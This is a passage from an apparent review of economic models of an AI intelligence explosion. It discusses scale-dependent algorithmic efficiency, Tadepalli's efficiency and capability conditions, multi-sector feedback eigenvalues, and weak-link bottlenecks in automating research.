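where ε is the elasticity of the gain with respect to compute. For a neutral improvement ε is zero. In the example with error exponents of 0.05 and 0.055 it is 0.1. Notable models' training compute has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so measured efficiency in that example would rise by 15% a year without any research.

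Efficiency measured this way is a residual, like Solow's. The analyst converts each model's performance into the compute that an older method would have needed, then divides by the compute the company used. This division gives physical compute an exponent of one. In the example, effective compute rises as C^1.1, so the correct exponent is 1.1, and the remaining factor of C^0.1 is counted as part of A.

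Controlled experiments can avoid the problem. Hernandez and Brown held performance at AlexNet's level, so growing compute did not inflate their 44-fold gain, but the figure may not apply to much larger runs. Most estimates for language models instead come from published models, including all the pretraining estimates that Anson Ho of Epoch AI collected in February 2026. The error bars on those estimates extend from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's own model had assumed that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill showed that this assumption could bias the estimated growth rate substantially, perhaps making it nine times too high.

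Training data is another input the calculation omits. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so progress of tenfold a year would imply a millionfold gain in efficiency. Ho finds this hard to explain by changes in model design and thinks much of it came from better data. Some of that data comes from other models. DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97% of the abilities of a larger model, BERT, with 3% of BERT's training compute. DistilBERT learned from BERT's outputs, but the 3% figure excludes the compute used to train BERT. This omission raises measured efficiency, just as uncounted schooling raises TFP.

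### Does scale dependence prevent an explosion?

Ho applies the argument to a software intelligence explosion, in which hardware stays fixed. If part of the measured progress came from larger training runs, then estimates of the returns to research, r, attribute to researchers some gains that depended on additional chips and would not occur in such an explosion.

Ho's higher estimate of software progress has the opposite effect on r. Earlier analyses assumed progress of about threefold a year, while his best guess, including post-training, is tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. On balance, he considers an explosion less likely than he did before but still possible, since automated researchers might find methods that are much better at existing scales, or improve the data instead. AI capabilities had risen over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and better data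 explains this more easily than scale-dependent methods do.

Davidson (2026) replied on 26 November in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. He accepts that scale dependence inflates r but argues that the effect is probably small, because its size depends on how much compute grows between comparisons. In his hypothetical example, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 operations and its best model of 2026, using improved methods, with three times as many. The company can calculate the gain from the new methods in two ways.

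| | Usual comparison | Compute held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used with the 2026 methods | 3 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Compute the 2025 methods would need to match the result | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Gain | about 3 | 2.5 |

The relevant figure for an explosion is the gain at fixed compute. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress every few months, when compute has had little time to grow. Measuring that often would bring their estimates closer to the fixed-compute gain. The usual comparison gives an unrounded gain of 3.3, which is 33% above the fixed-compute gain. If the year's improvements arrive evenly, a company could instead compare its latest methods with the previous quarter's and multiply the four quarterly gains. Compute would grow by about a third between comparisons, and each comparison would cover only a quarter of the improvements, so the overstatement for the year would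 fall to about 7%.

With annual comparisons, however, the correction is not small in Davidson's example. The estimate of r is proportional to the logarithm of the yearly efficiency gain, so lowering that gain from 3.3 times to 2.5 times reduces r by about a quarter. An r of 1.2 would fall to 0.9, below the threshold for an explosion. Frequent measurement inside companies also does not correct public estimates that cover a decade in which training compute grew by several powers of ten.

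Holding compute fixed could also slow the discovery of new methods, which Davidson's comparison does not measure. A company that compares its 2025 and 2026 methods at the same scale is still evaluating methods its researchers found while they had access to larger and larger runs. In the example with two slopes, a method that is four times as efficient as the old one in a large run looks worse in a small run, so researchers limited to small experiments might discard it.

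Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already divided innovations into those that depend on compute and those that do not. Co-author Henry Josephson argued in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest advances. The paper's experiments provide little support for this. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Josephson's article noted that the experiments tested only one compute-dependent innovation, multi-query attention, and measured its effect on loss. Multi-query attention is meant to make a finished model more efficient to run, which loss does not measure. The comparison of LSTMs with Transformers is better evidence that small experiments can understate a gain.

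Forethought describes scale-dependent methods as pools of possible discoveries that become accessible as training runs grow. If growing compute kept opening new pools, a laboratory with fixed compute would exhaust the current one, and β, the difficulty parameter, would be higher than historical data suggest. Forethought also describes how an explosion could be more likely than past rates of discovery suggest. If it began after training runs had reached 10^32 operations, there might be many methods to discover that are useless at 10^27.

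### The data that would decide it

A company could measure the bias in r by using its newest methods to train models at the scale of its older ones, then publishing the results next to the older methods' scaling curve, which relates loss to compute. If the gain were almost the same at the old scale as at the new one, software progress would be close to neutral. A much smaller gain at the old scale would mean that r is too high. Repeating this comparison for several generations of models would show how the gain at fixed compute changes as research effort grows. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode with Davidson and James Tillman, argues for publishing such data, which AI companies hold internally.

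AI companies have begun to publish records of their pretraining loss over time. Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November, and Kaplan released Anthropic's on 4 December. A fall in loss may come from a better method, a larger run or, if the method is scale-dependent, an interaction between them that cannot be attributed wholly to either. The interaction would be especially large if gw is right that OpenAI applied two years of delayed research and a big increase in compute at the same time.

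### How far the gains are local to one technique

Gundlach and colleagues' results support Atkinson and Stiglitz's conclusion that no single multiplier applies to every technique. Between 2012 and 2023, the same innovations multiplied effective compute by about 20 for someone training with 10^16 operations and by a factor in the thousands for a large company.

The cause is different, though. Atkinson and Stiglitz were concerned with the ratio of machines to workers, which stays the same when a farmer adds a second, identical farm. In AI, the absolute size of the training run matters. Two separate runs of 10^22 operations do not produce a model as good as one run of 2 × 10^22, so a small laboratory cannot obtain a large laboratory's gains by doing more runs of the same size.

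The Transformer became more valuable as training runs grew, so measured efficiency rose faster than researchers made discoveries. The effect is the opposite when farms replace scythes with combines, because they lose the gains from earlier improvements to scythes. A few AI methods behave more as Atkinson and Stiglitz expected. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training data helps in small runs, but with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

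Atkinson and Stiglitz's reasoning also limits how much scale dependence undermines takeoff models. A laboratory with fixed hardware would keep its training runs at roughly one size, like an economy that stays close to one technique. At that size, each gain can be expressed as one number, so A · C could be a reasonable description of the explosion itself. The problem is that forecasters estimate λ and β from years when training compute was growing about fourfold annually.

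## Separating AI efficiency from AI capability, 2026

Better software can increase a laboratory's research effort even if its training runs stay the same size. It can let the same chips run more AI researchers, or it can make each researcher more capable. Takeoff models built on Jones's equation convert both gains into one quantity of research labour, and so assume that enough weak researchers can do the work of one strong researcher. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) rejects that assumption and derives separate conditions for the two kinds of improvement.

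### First-year students and a leading researcher

Karthik Tadepalli, of the AI policy institute GovAI, illustrates the problem using the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Jones's equation, research labour is a total, so ability only affects how much each person adds to it. This implies that enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Radford, and that enough copies of a weak AI would replace a strong one, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

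Allowing for duplication does not solve the problem, because enough students can still match Radford in the model. If Radford has 1,000 times as many good ideas a year as one student, it takes a thousand students to match Radford when the duplication parameter, λ, is 1, and a million when λ is 0.5.

The assumption does less harm in ordinary growth theory, because a country's mix of weak and strong researchers changes slowly. A takeoff forecast may involve millions of AI researchers who are all better than people at some tasks and worse at others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes that AI research effort increases in line with the number of AI researchers, and calls this reasonable but open to disagreement. It also says that exceptional researchers can be hundreds of times more productive than their peers, but that ratio compares what people produce and does not show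 that several hundred ordinary researchers could have made the same discoveries.

*rTaste* (2026) compared single AI researchers with teams of the same model, each of which had a lead and a critic. For every five experiments proposed, the teams averaged 0.71 more sound, valuable and new ones than the single researchers, but the 95% interval (−0.10 to 1.52) includes zero. Claude Opus 5.5 did as well alone as in a team. Working in a team mostly improved the design of each experiment and did little to change which experiments were proposed. Results from small teams cannot be extrapolated to a million copies, but these give no sign that adding copies quickly makes up for lower ability.

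Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why adding more AI agents might never make up for their limited capability. They compare an AI agent to a short robot that picks apples quickly but cannot reach the top of the tree. Suppose the robot can reach 60% of the apples. Each day it picks half of those still within its reach, while a person picks a fifth of all the apples left on the tree.

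| Share of apples picked after | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 30% | 45% | 53% | 56% | 58% |
| Person alone | 20% | 36% | 49% | 59% | 67% |

The robot leads for three days and then falls behind permanently. A second robot would clear the low branches sooner but would still leave 40% of the apples. As Cunningham and Shetty put it, "two agents are not as good as two humans". Predicting progress in their model requires knowing both how many apples are left within the robot's reach and how many are left above it. With only the total, a tree with only high apples would look the same as one with only low apples.

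Cunningham and Shetty's evidence comes from early 2026, and models have improved considerably since. In one experiment, an agent tried about 700 changes to a small language model's training over two days and found about 20 that helped, which together made training about 11% faster. In a public contest to train a similar model as quickly as possible, people invented an optimizer that cut the time by 21%, whereas two patches by AI systems saved about 1% each. Cunningham and Shetty expect each new generation of agents to bring a burst of progress that soon fades, unless the agents' discoveries make the next generation's improvement larger than the last. As Tadepalli points out, they treat AI labour as abundant, so their model covers what AI can do but not how much of it a laboratory can afford.

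### Training efficiency and inference efficiency

Chan and colleagues write that A should in principle include both efficiency improvements, which let new systems do the same tasks with less compute or data, and capability improvements, which let them do tasks that earlier systems did worse or could not do. But they find it unclear how A should weigh one against the other. If A measures the efficiency of running models, a discovery that halves the compute needed to run a model doubles A. But if a discovery lets the model find faults in training runs that no earlier model could find, nothing determines how much A should rise.

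Training compute is the computation used to create a model, and inference compute is the computation used to run it. Better training efficiency produces more capable AI researchers, while better inference efficiency lets the same chips run more of them. Most published estimates of r, the returns to research, are based on training efficiency. Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows how similar the returns would be for inference efficiency.

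The two kinds of efficiency may have grown at similar rates. Tadepalli cites an estimate that the inference compute needed to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, has fallen by a factor of 3.2 a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8. The pretraining compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year between 2012 and 2023. The two estimates cover different periods, and the interval for inference is wide.

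The prices that customers pay for a fixed level of performance have fallen much faster, by 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the benchmark. These prices also reflect cheaper hardware, changes in profit margins and the use of more training compute to reduce inference compute. A company can reach the same performance with a smaller model, which is cheaper to run, by training it for longer than would normally be economical or on a larger model's outputs. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold requires ten to a hundred times as much training compute. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would have to take that compute from other work, so falling prices overstate how fast its AI workforce could grow through better software alone.

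### Research as a set of tasks

Tadepalli keeps Jones's equation for A but replaces research labour with research output, R:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

R depends on a range of tasks. AI can do a share α of them, and people have to do the rest. AI labour and human labour are interchangeable within an automated task, but different tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution, σ, below one.

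The supply of AI labour is X = ν · Z, where Z is the fixed stock of inference compute and ν is efficiency, the research output that one unit of compute supplies on an automated task. The number of human researchers, H, is also fixed. Two more equations connect AI's efficiency and capability with A:

ν = c · A^η

1 − α = A^(−μ)

A 1% rise in A therefore increases efficiency by η% and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. If μ is 0.5, that share halves each time A quadruples. The share never reaches zero, so AI research is never fully automated in this model, whereas earlier models assumed full automation from the start.

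Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, had already named the same three ingredients for research in any field: the share of tasks that AI performs, its productivity at them and the strength of bottlenecks. (This is a different economist from Charles Jones, whose equation the takeoff models use.)

Tadepalli assumes that a laboratory assigns people and compute to tasks so as to maximise R. The general formula is long, but with σ at 0.5 it becomes

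1/R = α²/X + (1−α)²/H

This applies as long as each automated task receives more labour than each human task. Otherwise, some people return to the automated tasks and R equals H + X. The table gives research output as a multiple of what the people would produce without AI.

| Share of tasks automated | AI labour 10 times human labour | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
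| 90% | 11 | 55 | 93 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 926 |

In the top row, a hundredfold increase in AI labour raises output by almost nothing. Everyone works on the half of the tasks that AI cannot do, which puts twice as many people on each, and even unlimited AI labour could raise output only fourfold. In the column where AI labour is 10 times human labour, automating more than 90% of tasks does not raise output further. The laboratory can use AI on more tasks, but it has no more AI labour to assign to them.

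### Two conditions for an explosion

The same limits determine whether progress can keep accelerating. Suppose first that human tasks do not hold research back. Output then grows in proportion to AI labour, which rises as A^η, and Jones's equation gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λη − β)

Growth speeds up if λη > β, the efficiency condition. When η = 1, this becomes λ > β, the closed-loop condition from the earlier takeoff models.

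Suppose instead that AI labour is unlimited. Human tasks cap research output at H / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ)), and since 1 − α equals A^(−μ), the cap rises in proportion to A^(μ/(1−σ)). Growth speeds up if λμ > (1−σ)β, the capability condition. This condition is easier to satisfy when σ is close to one, because a shortage of human work then limits output less.

An explosion requires both conditions, because the slower of the two eventually limits research. The examples below use λ = 1, β = 1 and σ = 0.5. If η = 1.5 and μ = 0.3, only efficiency improves fast enough. AI becomes extremely productive at the tasks it can do, while the remaining human tasks account for a growing share of research costs. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who described how slowly improving activities come to dominate an economy's costs. If η = 0.6 and μ = 1, only capability improves fast enough. AI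 takes over nearly every task, but its workforce grows too slowly to keep up with the rising difficulty of research. In both examples, each doubling of A eventually lowers its growth rate by about 24%, and raising the larger parameter would not prevent this.

Tadepalli compares efficiency improvements to population growth in Jones's theory. A fixed number of people cannot sustain constant growth in A, however widely they spread their efforts, and neither can a fixed amount of AI labour.

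### How fast each margin has improved

η and μ can't be observed directly, but growth rates can be used in their place. When research effort and A both grow steadily, λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of A. The efficiency returns, λη/β, then equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The capability returns equal the rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks, divided by (1−σ) times the growth rate of research effort. Both returns must exceed one.

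Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers the shrinking human share from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes with 50% probability, measured by how long a skilled person takes. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer, and that the share of working hours in tasks longer than T falls as T^(−k) once T is large. With k at 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work.

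| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of AI efficiency per year | 0.92 (2.5-fold) | 0.42–2.02 |
| Growth of research staff per year | 0.86 (2.4-fold) | 0.64–1.15 |
| Growth of the time horizon per year | 1.93 (6.9-fold) | 1.57–2.36 |
| Share of that growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 |
| k, for the distribution of task lengths | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 |
| σ, for substitution between tasks | 0.61 | 0–0.83 |

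The efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. For the capability returns, Tadepalli multiplies k by software's share and by the growth of the time horizon, then divides by (1−σ) times the growth of staff. With unrounded inputs, this gives 3.45. Each doubling of cumulative research effort would then make AI 2.1 times as efficient and raise the cap set by human tasks about 11-fold.

Both central estimates exceed one, but a simulation with 200,000 random draws of the inputs gives 95% intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Both conditions hold in 49% of draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of draws, a result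 Tadepalli considers more robust.

Knowing the exact growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined. An explosion occurs in 85% of the draws in the fastest fifth for efficiency growth and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

That growth rate is a weighted average of four estimates, and the choice of weights can move the result across the threshold. The estimate from inference, 1.17 a year, gets half the weight. Three estimates from training get one sixth each: 0.99 for language models, 0.92 for image classifiers and 0.09 for the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues found equally useful at every scale. The last figure seems too low for this purpose, because switching to Transformers also saved compute in small runs of a fixed size. At 10^16 operations, total efficiency rose about 20-fold in eleven years, or 0.27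 a year. Using 0.27 instead of 0.09 would raise the efficiency returns to 1.10, and dropping this estimate would raise them to 1.26. But if experimental compute counts as a research input, research effort has grown by 1.15 a year and the efficiency returns fall to 0.80. Counting any AI assistance that staff numbers leave out would lower both returns.

The capability estimate has a larger margin for error but weaker data. Tadepalli calculates k from only 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. The capability returns would still be about 1.4 with k at the bottom of its range, and about 1.3 with σ at zero. If both were that low, the returns would be 0.5. METR also acknowledges that its tasks have automatic scoring, a clear scope and little outside context, unlike much real work. And task length may be a poor guide to the ability that distinguishes Radford from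 a student, since choosing a research direction well may take no longer than choosing it badly.

### Why arbitrary units do not move the threshold

A has no natural unit in this model. Rescaling it changes the difficulty parameter, β, as it did for chips and crops, but does not change the explosion threshold. Suppose a second forecaster uses B = A^m. Then A^η = B^(η/m) and A^(−μ) = B^(−μ/m), so η, μ and β are all divided by m while λ stays the same, and m cancels in λη/β and λμ/β. The following example uses λ = 1 and m = 2.

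| | Technology measured by A | Measured by B = A² |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| η | 1 | 0.5 |
| λ/β | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Efficiency returns, λη/β | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The ratio r = λ/β doubles when the units change, although AI itself is the same. The second forecaster would get a wrong result by comparing the table's value of 2.5 with a threshold of one. That comparison is valid only when η is 1, that is, when a 1% gain on the chosen scale supplies exactly 1% more research labour.

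For inference efficiency, η is 1 by definition, but for training efficiency it is an empirical quantity. Suppose r is 1.2 when A stands for training efficiency. If a 1% gain in training efficiency is worth 1% more researchers, the returns are 1.2 and progress accelerates. If it is worth 0.8% more, the returns are 0.96 and progress slows, and if it is worth 1.5% more, they are 1.8. The estimates of r discussed so far are therefore not enough to determine whether an explosion would occur, even if every growth rate behind them is correct.

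Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, divide this connection into two steps. They define A by training compute and keep AI capability as a separate variable. Progress sustains its own acceleration when

returns to research · (rise in research effort per 1% rise in capability) · (rise in capability per 1% rise in A) > 1

where the two rises are also percentages. Their model avoids any exchange rate between mediocre and brilliant researchers. They consider the "returns to intelligence" poorly understood but hope to measure the effect of capability on research effort without a full theory of it. Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, they calculate that a one-point rise would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest about 9% since the launch of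 coding agents, or three-fifths of what an explosion requires. The figure comes from a rough calculation, and Cunningham and colleagues see evidence that it has been rising.

Dividing the parameters by m covers only changes of scale that raise A to a power. Ord considers more general changes, such as replacing A with its logarithm. If A grows as e^(t²), where t is time, its growth rate is 2t, which rises forever. Its logarithm is t², whose growth rate is 2/t, which falls forever. A forecaster who measures A would therefore report acceleration, while one who measures its logarithm would report a slowdown. They would still agree on whether A becomes infinite at a finite date, because A grows without limit exactly when its logarithm does. In Tadepalli's model, every lasting acceleration makes A infinite at a finite date, so the thresholds for acceleration and infinity coincide. Outside such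 power-law models, only the threshold for infinity is unaffected by a change to logarithms.

Even that threshold depends on the scale if one measure has an upper limit and the other does not. For example, an AI's average time between mistakes goes to infinity as its accuracy approaches 100%. Ord regards METR's time horizon as also unbounded in this way. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task METR tests, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. Under Tadepalli's formula, that system would count as able to do all AI research.

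### What the model still treats as one number

Tadepalli's model replaces a single stock of research labour with two quantities, α and ν, but calculates both from one technology level, A. A laboratory in the model therefore cannot make progress on efficiency alone or move researchers between efficiency and capability. Real laboratories can do both to some extent, since some staff work on making models cheaper to run and others on teaching them new skills. If efficiency is the bottleneck, a laboratory would have reason to shift people towards it, and historical growth rates would understate how fast efficiency could improve.

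The model's use of a single technology level, A, also weakens Tadepalli's policy conclusion. In the model, a limit on efficiency progress would prevent an explosion however fast capability improved, and at the baseline estimate it would need to reduce the efficiency returns by only about 6%. Such a limit would lower η and leave μ unchanged, but the model includes no way for a regulator to do this when the same software advances drive both efficiency and capability.

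Tadepalli still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within each task. If a model writes better code at the same cost, Tadepalli counts the improvement as efficiency, as though the model had written more code of the old quality. Tadepalli admits that the objection about students and Radford "still applies", but considers the assumption easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole. This is reasonable for work such as running a standard test, where a slower or less reliable worker can try again, but much less convincing for choosing what to investigate. If one of the tasks is to propose the next big change in model design, the assumption again implies that enough students would match Radford at it.

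### Would more intelligent AI make the explosion larger?

Some critics think the simple model is instead too conservative. Ord points out that if A only increases the number of human-level AI researchers, the model describes an "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion". The AI systems could also do research that makes their successors more intelligent, and they would presumably choose the best mixture of the two. Ord therefore treats the simple model as a lower bound of sorts. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise predicts that total research effort will grow much faster if AI researchers become smarter as well as cheaper. Chan and colleagues add that if no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius, gains in capability may be worth more than the proportional increase in labour they assume.

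The implausibility of replacing Radford with students supports two opposite corrections, depending on how much of AI research AI can already do. Ord's argument starts from AI that does research as well as people do. From that point, an additional way to improve cannot slow the process down if laboratories use it only when it helps. Before that point, counting AI researchers can greatly exaggerate their effect. In the top-right cell of the research output table, AI labour is 1,000 times human labour but covers only half the tasks. Adding up the labour suggests a 1,001-fold increase in research, whereas the task model gives a fourfold increase.

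Tadepalli's estimate does not settle how large the correction should be after full automation, because the model always leaves some tasks to people. The model also counts superhuman judgement about research directions only as extra efficiency at one task. Tadepalli acknowledges that this leaves out an explosion driven by such judgement, which is important in other forecasts. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI systems are already better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will succeed.

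Neither Tadepalli's model nor the simple one includes the compute needed for experiments. If labour and experiments are complements, a million more researchers would mostly wait for chips. Better judgement could also ease this shortage, because a researcher who chooses better experiments needs fewer of them. *TasteVal* (2026) tries to measure this ability. The AI under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs the experiments. A model with twice the baseline's "taste" reaches its score in half the time on the same hardware.

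In this benchmark, taste is a multiplier on experimental compute, much as algorithmic efficiency is a multiplier on training compute. The definition again expresses quality as a quantity, which works as long as the weaker researcher would eventually reach the same result. The multiplier has no finite value for a discovery that the weaker researcher would never make.

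## Models with several linked AI technologies, 2026

AI software is only one of the technologies in the feedback loop. Better software helps engineers design chips, better chips let a laboratory run more AI researchers, and revenue from both pays for more research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) give each sector its own technology level, much as the variety and quality models of the 1990s gave each product its own quality. They work out when a group of technologies can accelerate even though none could alone.

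### Two technologies that help each other

In their model, discoveries in one sector also make research in other sectors more productive. Take an example with invented numbers, where A_S is the level of AI software and A_C the level of chips:

dA_S/dt = a · A_S^0.5 · A_C^0.5

dA_C/dt = b · A_S^0.6 · A_C^0.5

Here a and b are constants, and the left side of each equation is the amount that research adds to that technology per year. The exponents are elasticities, which together form the feedback matrix.

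| 1% rise in | Yearly addition to software | Yearly addition to chips |
|---|---|---|
| software | +0.5% | +0.6% |
| chips | +0.5% | +0.5% |

Neither technology could keep accelerating alone. If software improves by 1% while chips stay the same, the yearly addition to software rises by only 0.5%, so software's percentage growth rate falls. Chips alone would slow down in the same way. The one-technology loop gives the same feedback of 0.5 when λ is 1 and β is 1.5.

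If software improves by 1% and chips by 1.1%, the addition to software rises by 0.5 + 0.55 = 1.05%, and the addition to chips by 0.6 + 0.55 = 1.15%. Each addition rises by more than the technology it adds to, so both growth rates go up.

The largest eigenvalue of the matrix measures this effect. When the technologies improve in the right proportion, here about 1 to 1.1, every yearly addition rises by the same multiple of the rise in its own technology. The eigenvalue is that multiple:

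0.5 + √(0.5 · 0.6) ≈ 1.05

Progress accelerates without any growth in outside inputs if the largest eigenvalue exceeds one, a result that Cunningham and colleagues take from Davidson's group. For two technologies that would each slow down alone, the condition amounts to

(1 − own feedback of software) · (1 − own feedback of chips) < product of the two cross feedbacks

In the example, the left side is 0.25 and the right side is 0.30. If better software helped chip design with an elasticity of 0.4 instead of 0.6, the right side would be 0.20 and progress in both technologies would slow. If software did not help chip design, progress in chips would slow, and progress in software would eventually slow too, however much software gained from better chips.

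As in Tadepalli's model, changing the units cannot move the result across the threshold. For example, measuring software by its square only changes the eigenvalue from 1.05 to 1.03.

An eigenvalue just above one produces a very slow explosion. In the example, each doubling of software raises its growth rate by about 3.5%. The equations reach infinity after about 29 years if software doubles in the first year, and after about a thousand years if it starts by growing at 2% a year, like income per person in the United States.

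### An explosion with 13% of tasks automated

The model by Davidson's group also has an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research and more computers. Output in this loop can be a single company's revenue rather than GDP. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies already spend revenue from better models on chips and data.

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues estimate whether the loops are strong enough using labour's share of income, the rate at which returns to research diminish in each technology sector, and the share of tasks that AI performs in each sector. They take the rates of diminishing returns from Bloom and colleagues and from *Algorithmic progress in language models*.

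| Tasks that AI performs | Result |
|---|---|
| 8% in every sector | long-run growth rate doubles |
| 13% in every sector | growth becomes explosive |
| all of software research, 5% in other sectors | singularity within six years |

Automating the first 8% of tasks doubles growth, and automating another 5% removes any limit to it. The multiplier in the one-technology loop, r / (1 − r), also rises faster as r increases, and grows without limit as r approaches 1.

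Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods, because returns to research have diminished much more slowly for hardware than for other technologies. A model with software as its only technology leaves out hardware, so it may show software falling short of the threshold when software and chips together would exceed it.

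The six-year result needs more caution than the thresholds, because a loop that depends on new chip factories is unlikely to become as fast as Ord says a singularity requires. Davidson and colleagues also obtained all three results in the table under the generous assumption that plentiful work on some tasks can always make up for scarce work on others. This assumption follows from their use of a Cobb-Douglas formula to combine tasks, which has an elasticity of substitution, σ, of exactly one.

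Suppose AI increases the output of tasks worth 13% of costs a thousandfold. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, total output rises by a factor of 1,000^0.13, or about 2.5, and would keep rising if AI did more. With σ at 0.5, total output rises by only 15%, and unlimited output of the same tasks would add almost nothing more.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build their forecast on the second kind of economy. They call tasks "weak links" when σ is below one, because output then depends mainly on whichever tasks are scarcest. If machines could perform tasks worth a share s of GDP in unlimited amounts, and nothing else changed, GDP would rise by a factor of

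(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. Unlimited software would therefore raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. They put all cognitive work at a third of GDP. With unlimited performance of that work, GDP would rise by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3, rise by 50% if σ is 0.5, and more than triple if σ is 0.75.

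Jones and Tonetti also find that past growth came mostly from moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster. If American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened, even if machines had improved just as much. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT when each task was automated, a step they call "heroic". If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT reported, machines are estimated to improve 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, rather than 3.6.

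For the future, they return to a single stock of ideas, which follows Jones's equation with λ = 1 and β = 3. A 1% rise in this stock makes people 0.5% more productive at their tasks and machines about 4% more productive, or 10% if machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as those in the computer industry.

In the slower version, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than with a constant growth rate. In the faster version, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some tasks always require people. If people must always perform 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. The paper is a preliminary draft, and Jones and Tonetti warn that the numbers may change.

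### Can automation outrun the weak links?

Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks matter. As AI workers accumulate, each additional one contributes less because the remaining tasks still depend on people, an effect they call "endogenous dampening". But they show AI can offset this effect if it takes over new tasks fast enough.

In Jones and Tonetti's equations, the same workers concentrate on fewer tasks as the share of tasks that need people shrinks. If this share shrinks at the rate x, effective labour grows by x / (1 − σ) from this alone. With σ at 0.3, a shrinkage of 1.7% a year, the starting value in their slower version, contributes 2.4 percentage points of growth, and the 4% in their faster version contributes 5.7. Each halving of the human share makes effective labour 2.7 times as large, so an economy that halved the share every year would grow at an unprecedented rate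 despite its weak links. Tadepalli's capability condition describes the same race between automation and weak links in AI research.

The two groups therefore disagree more about how quickly AI will take over the remaining tasks than about how bottlenecks work. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) expects large gains only once machines have removed the vast majority of weak links. He observes that computers can invert a matrix quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a response to a talk by Jones, Bayesian Investor reports that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario. Bayesian Investor predicts at least 30% by then, expecting automation to happen earlier.

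A forecast that uses one stock of ideas for the whole economy is poorly suited to settling this. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that such a stock doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it cannot represent AI that improves itself. In Jones and Tonetti's calibration the stock grows by about 1% a year, whereas the efficiency of AI software doubles in less than a year. Coey also expects companies to direct research at the bottleneck tasks, where the rewards are greatest, as inventors do in Acemoglu's models. The network model has the separate technologies that Coey asks for, but its six-year result leaves out weak links, so neither forecast includes both features.

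### Growth spurts inside AI software

Weak links can also occur within AI software. Cunningham and colleagues describe a model whose overall efficiency, A, depends on two algorithms that it needs equally. The compute costs of the two add up:

1/A = 1/A_1 + 1/A_2

AI helps researchers improve only the second algorithm. If each algorithm uses half the compute at the start, reducing the second's use to zero would only halve the total, so A can at most double.

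| Improvement in the second algorithm | Overall efficiency | Second algorithm's share of the remaining cost |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2-fold | 1.33 | 33% |
| 4-fold | 1.60 | 20% |
| 10-fold | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100-fold | 1.98 | 1% |
| unlimited | 2.00 | 0% |

The last column also gives the percentage of each further improvement that reaches A, using the weak-link formula with σ at 0.5. If AI doubled the second algorithm's efficiency every quarter, overall efficiency would rise by 33% in the first quarter, 20% in the second, 11% in the third and 6% in the fourth.

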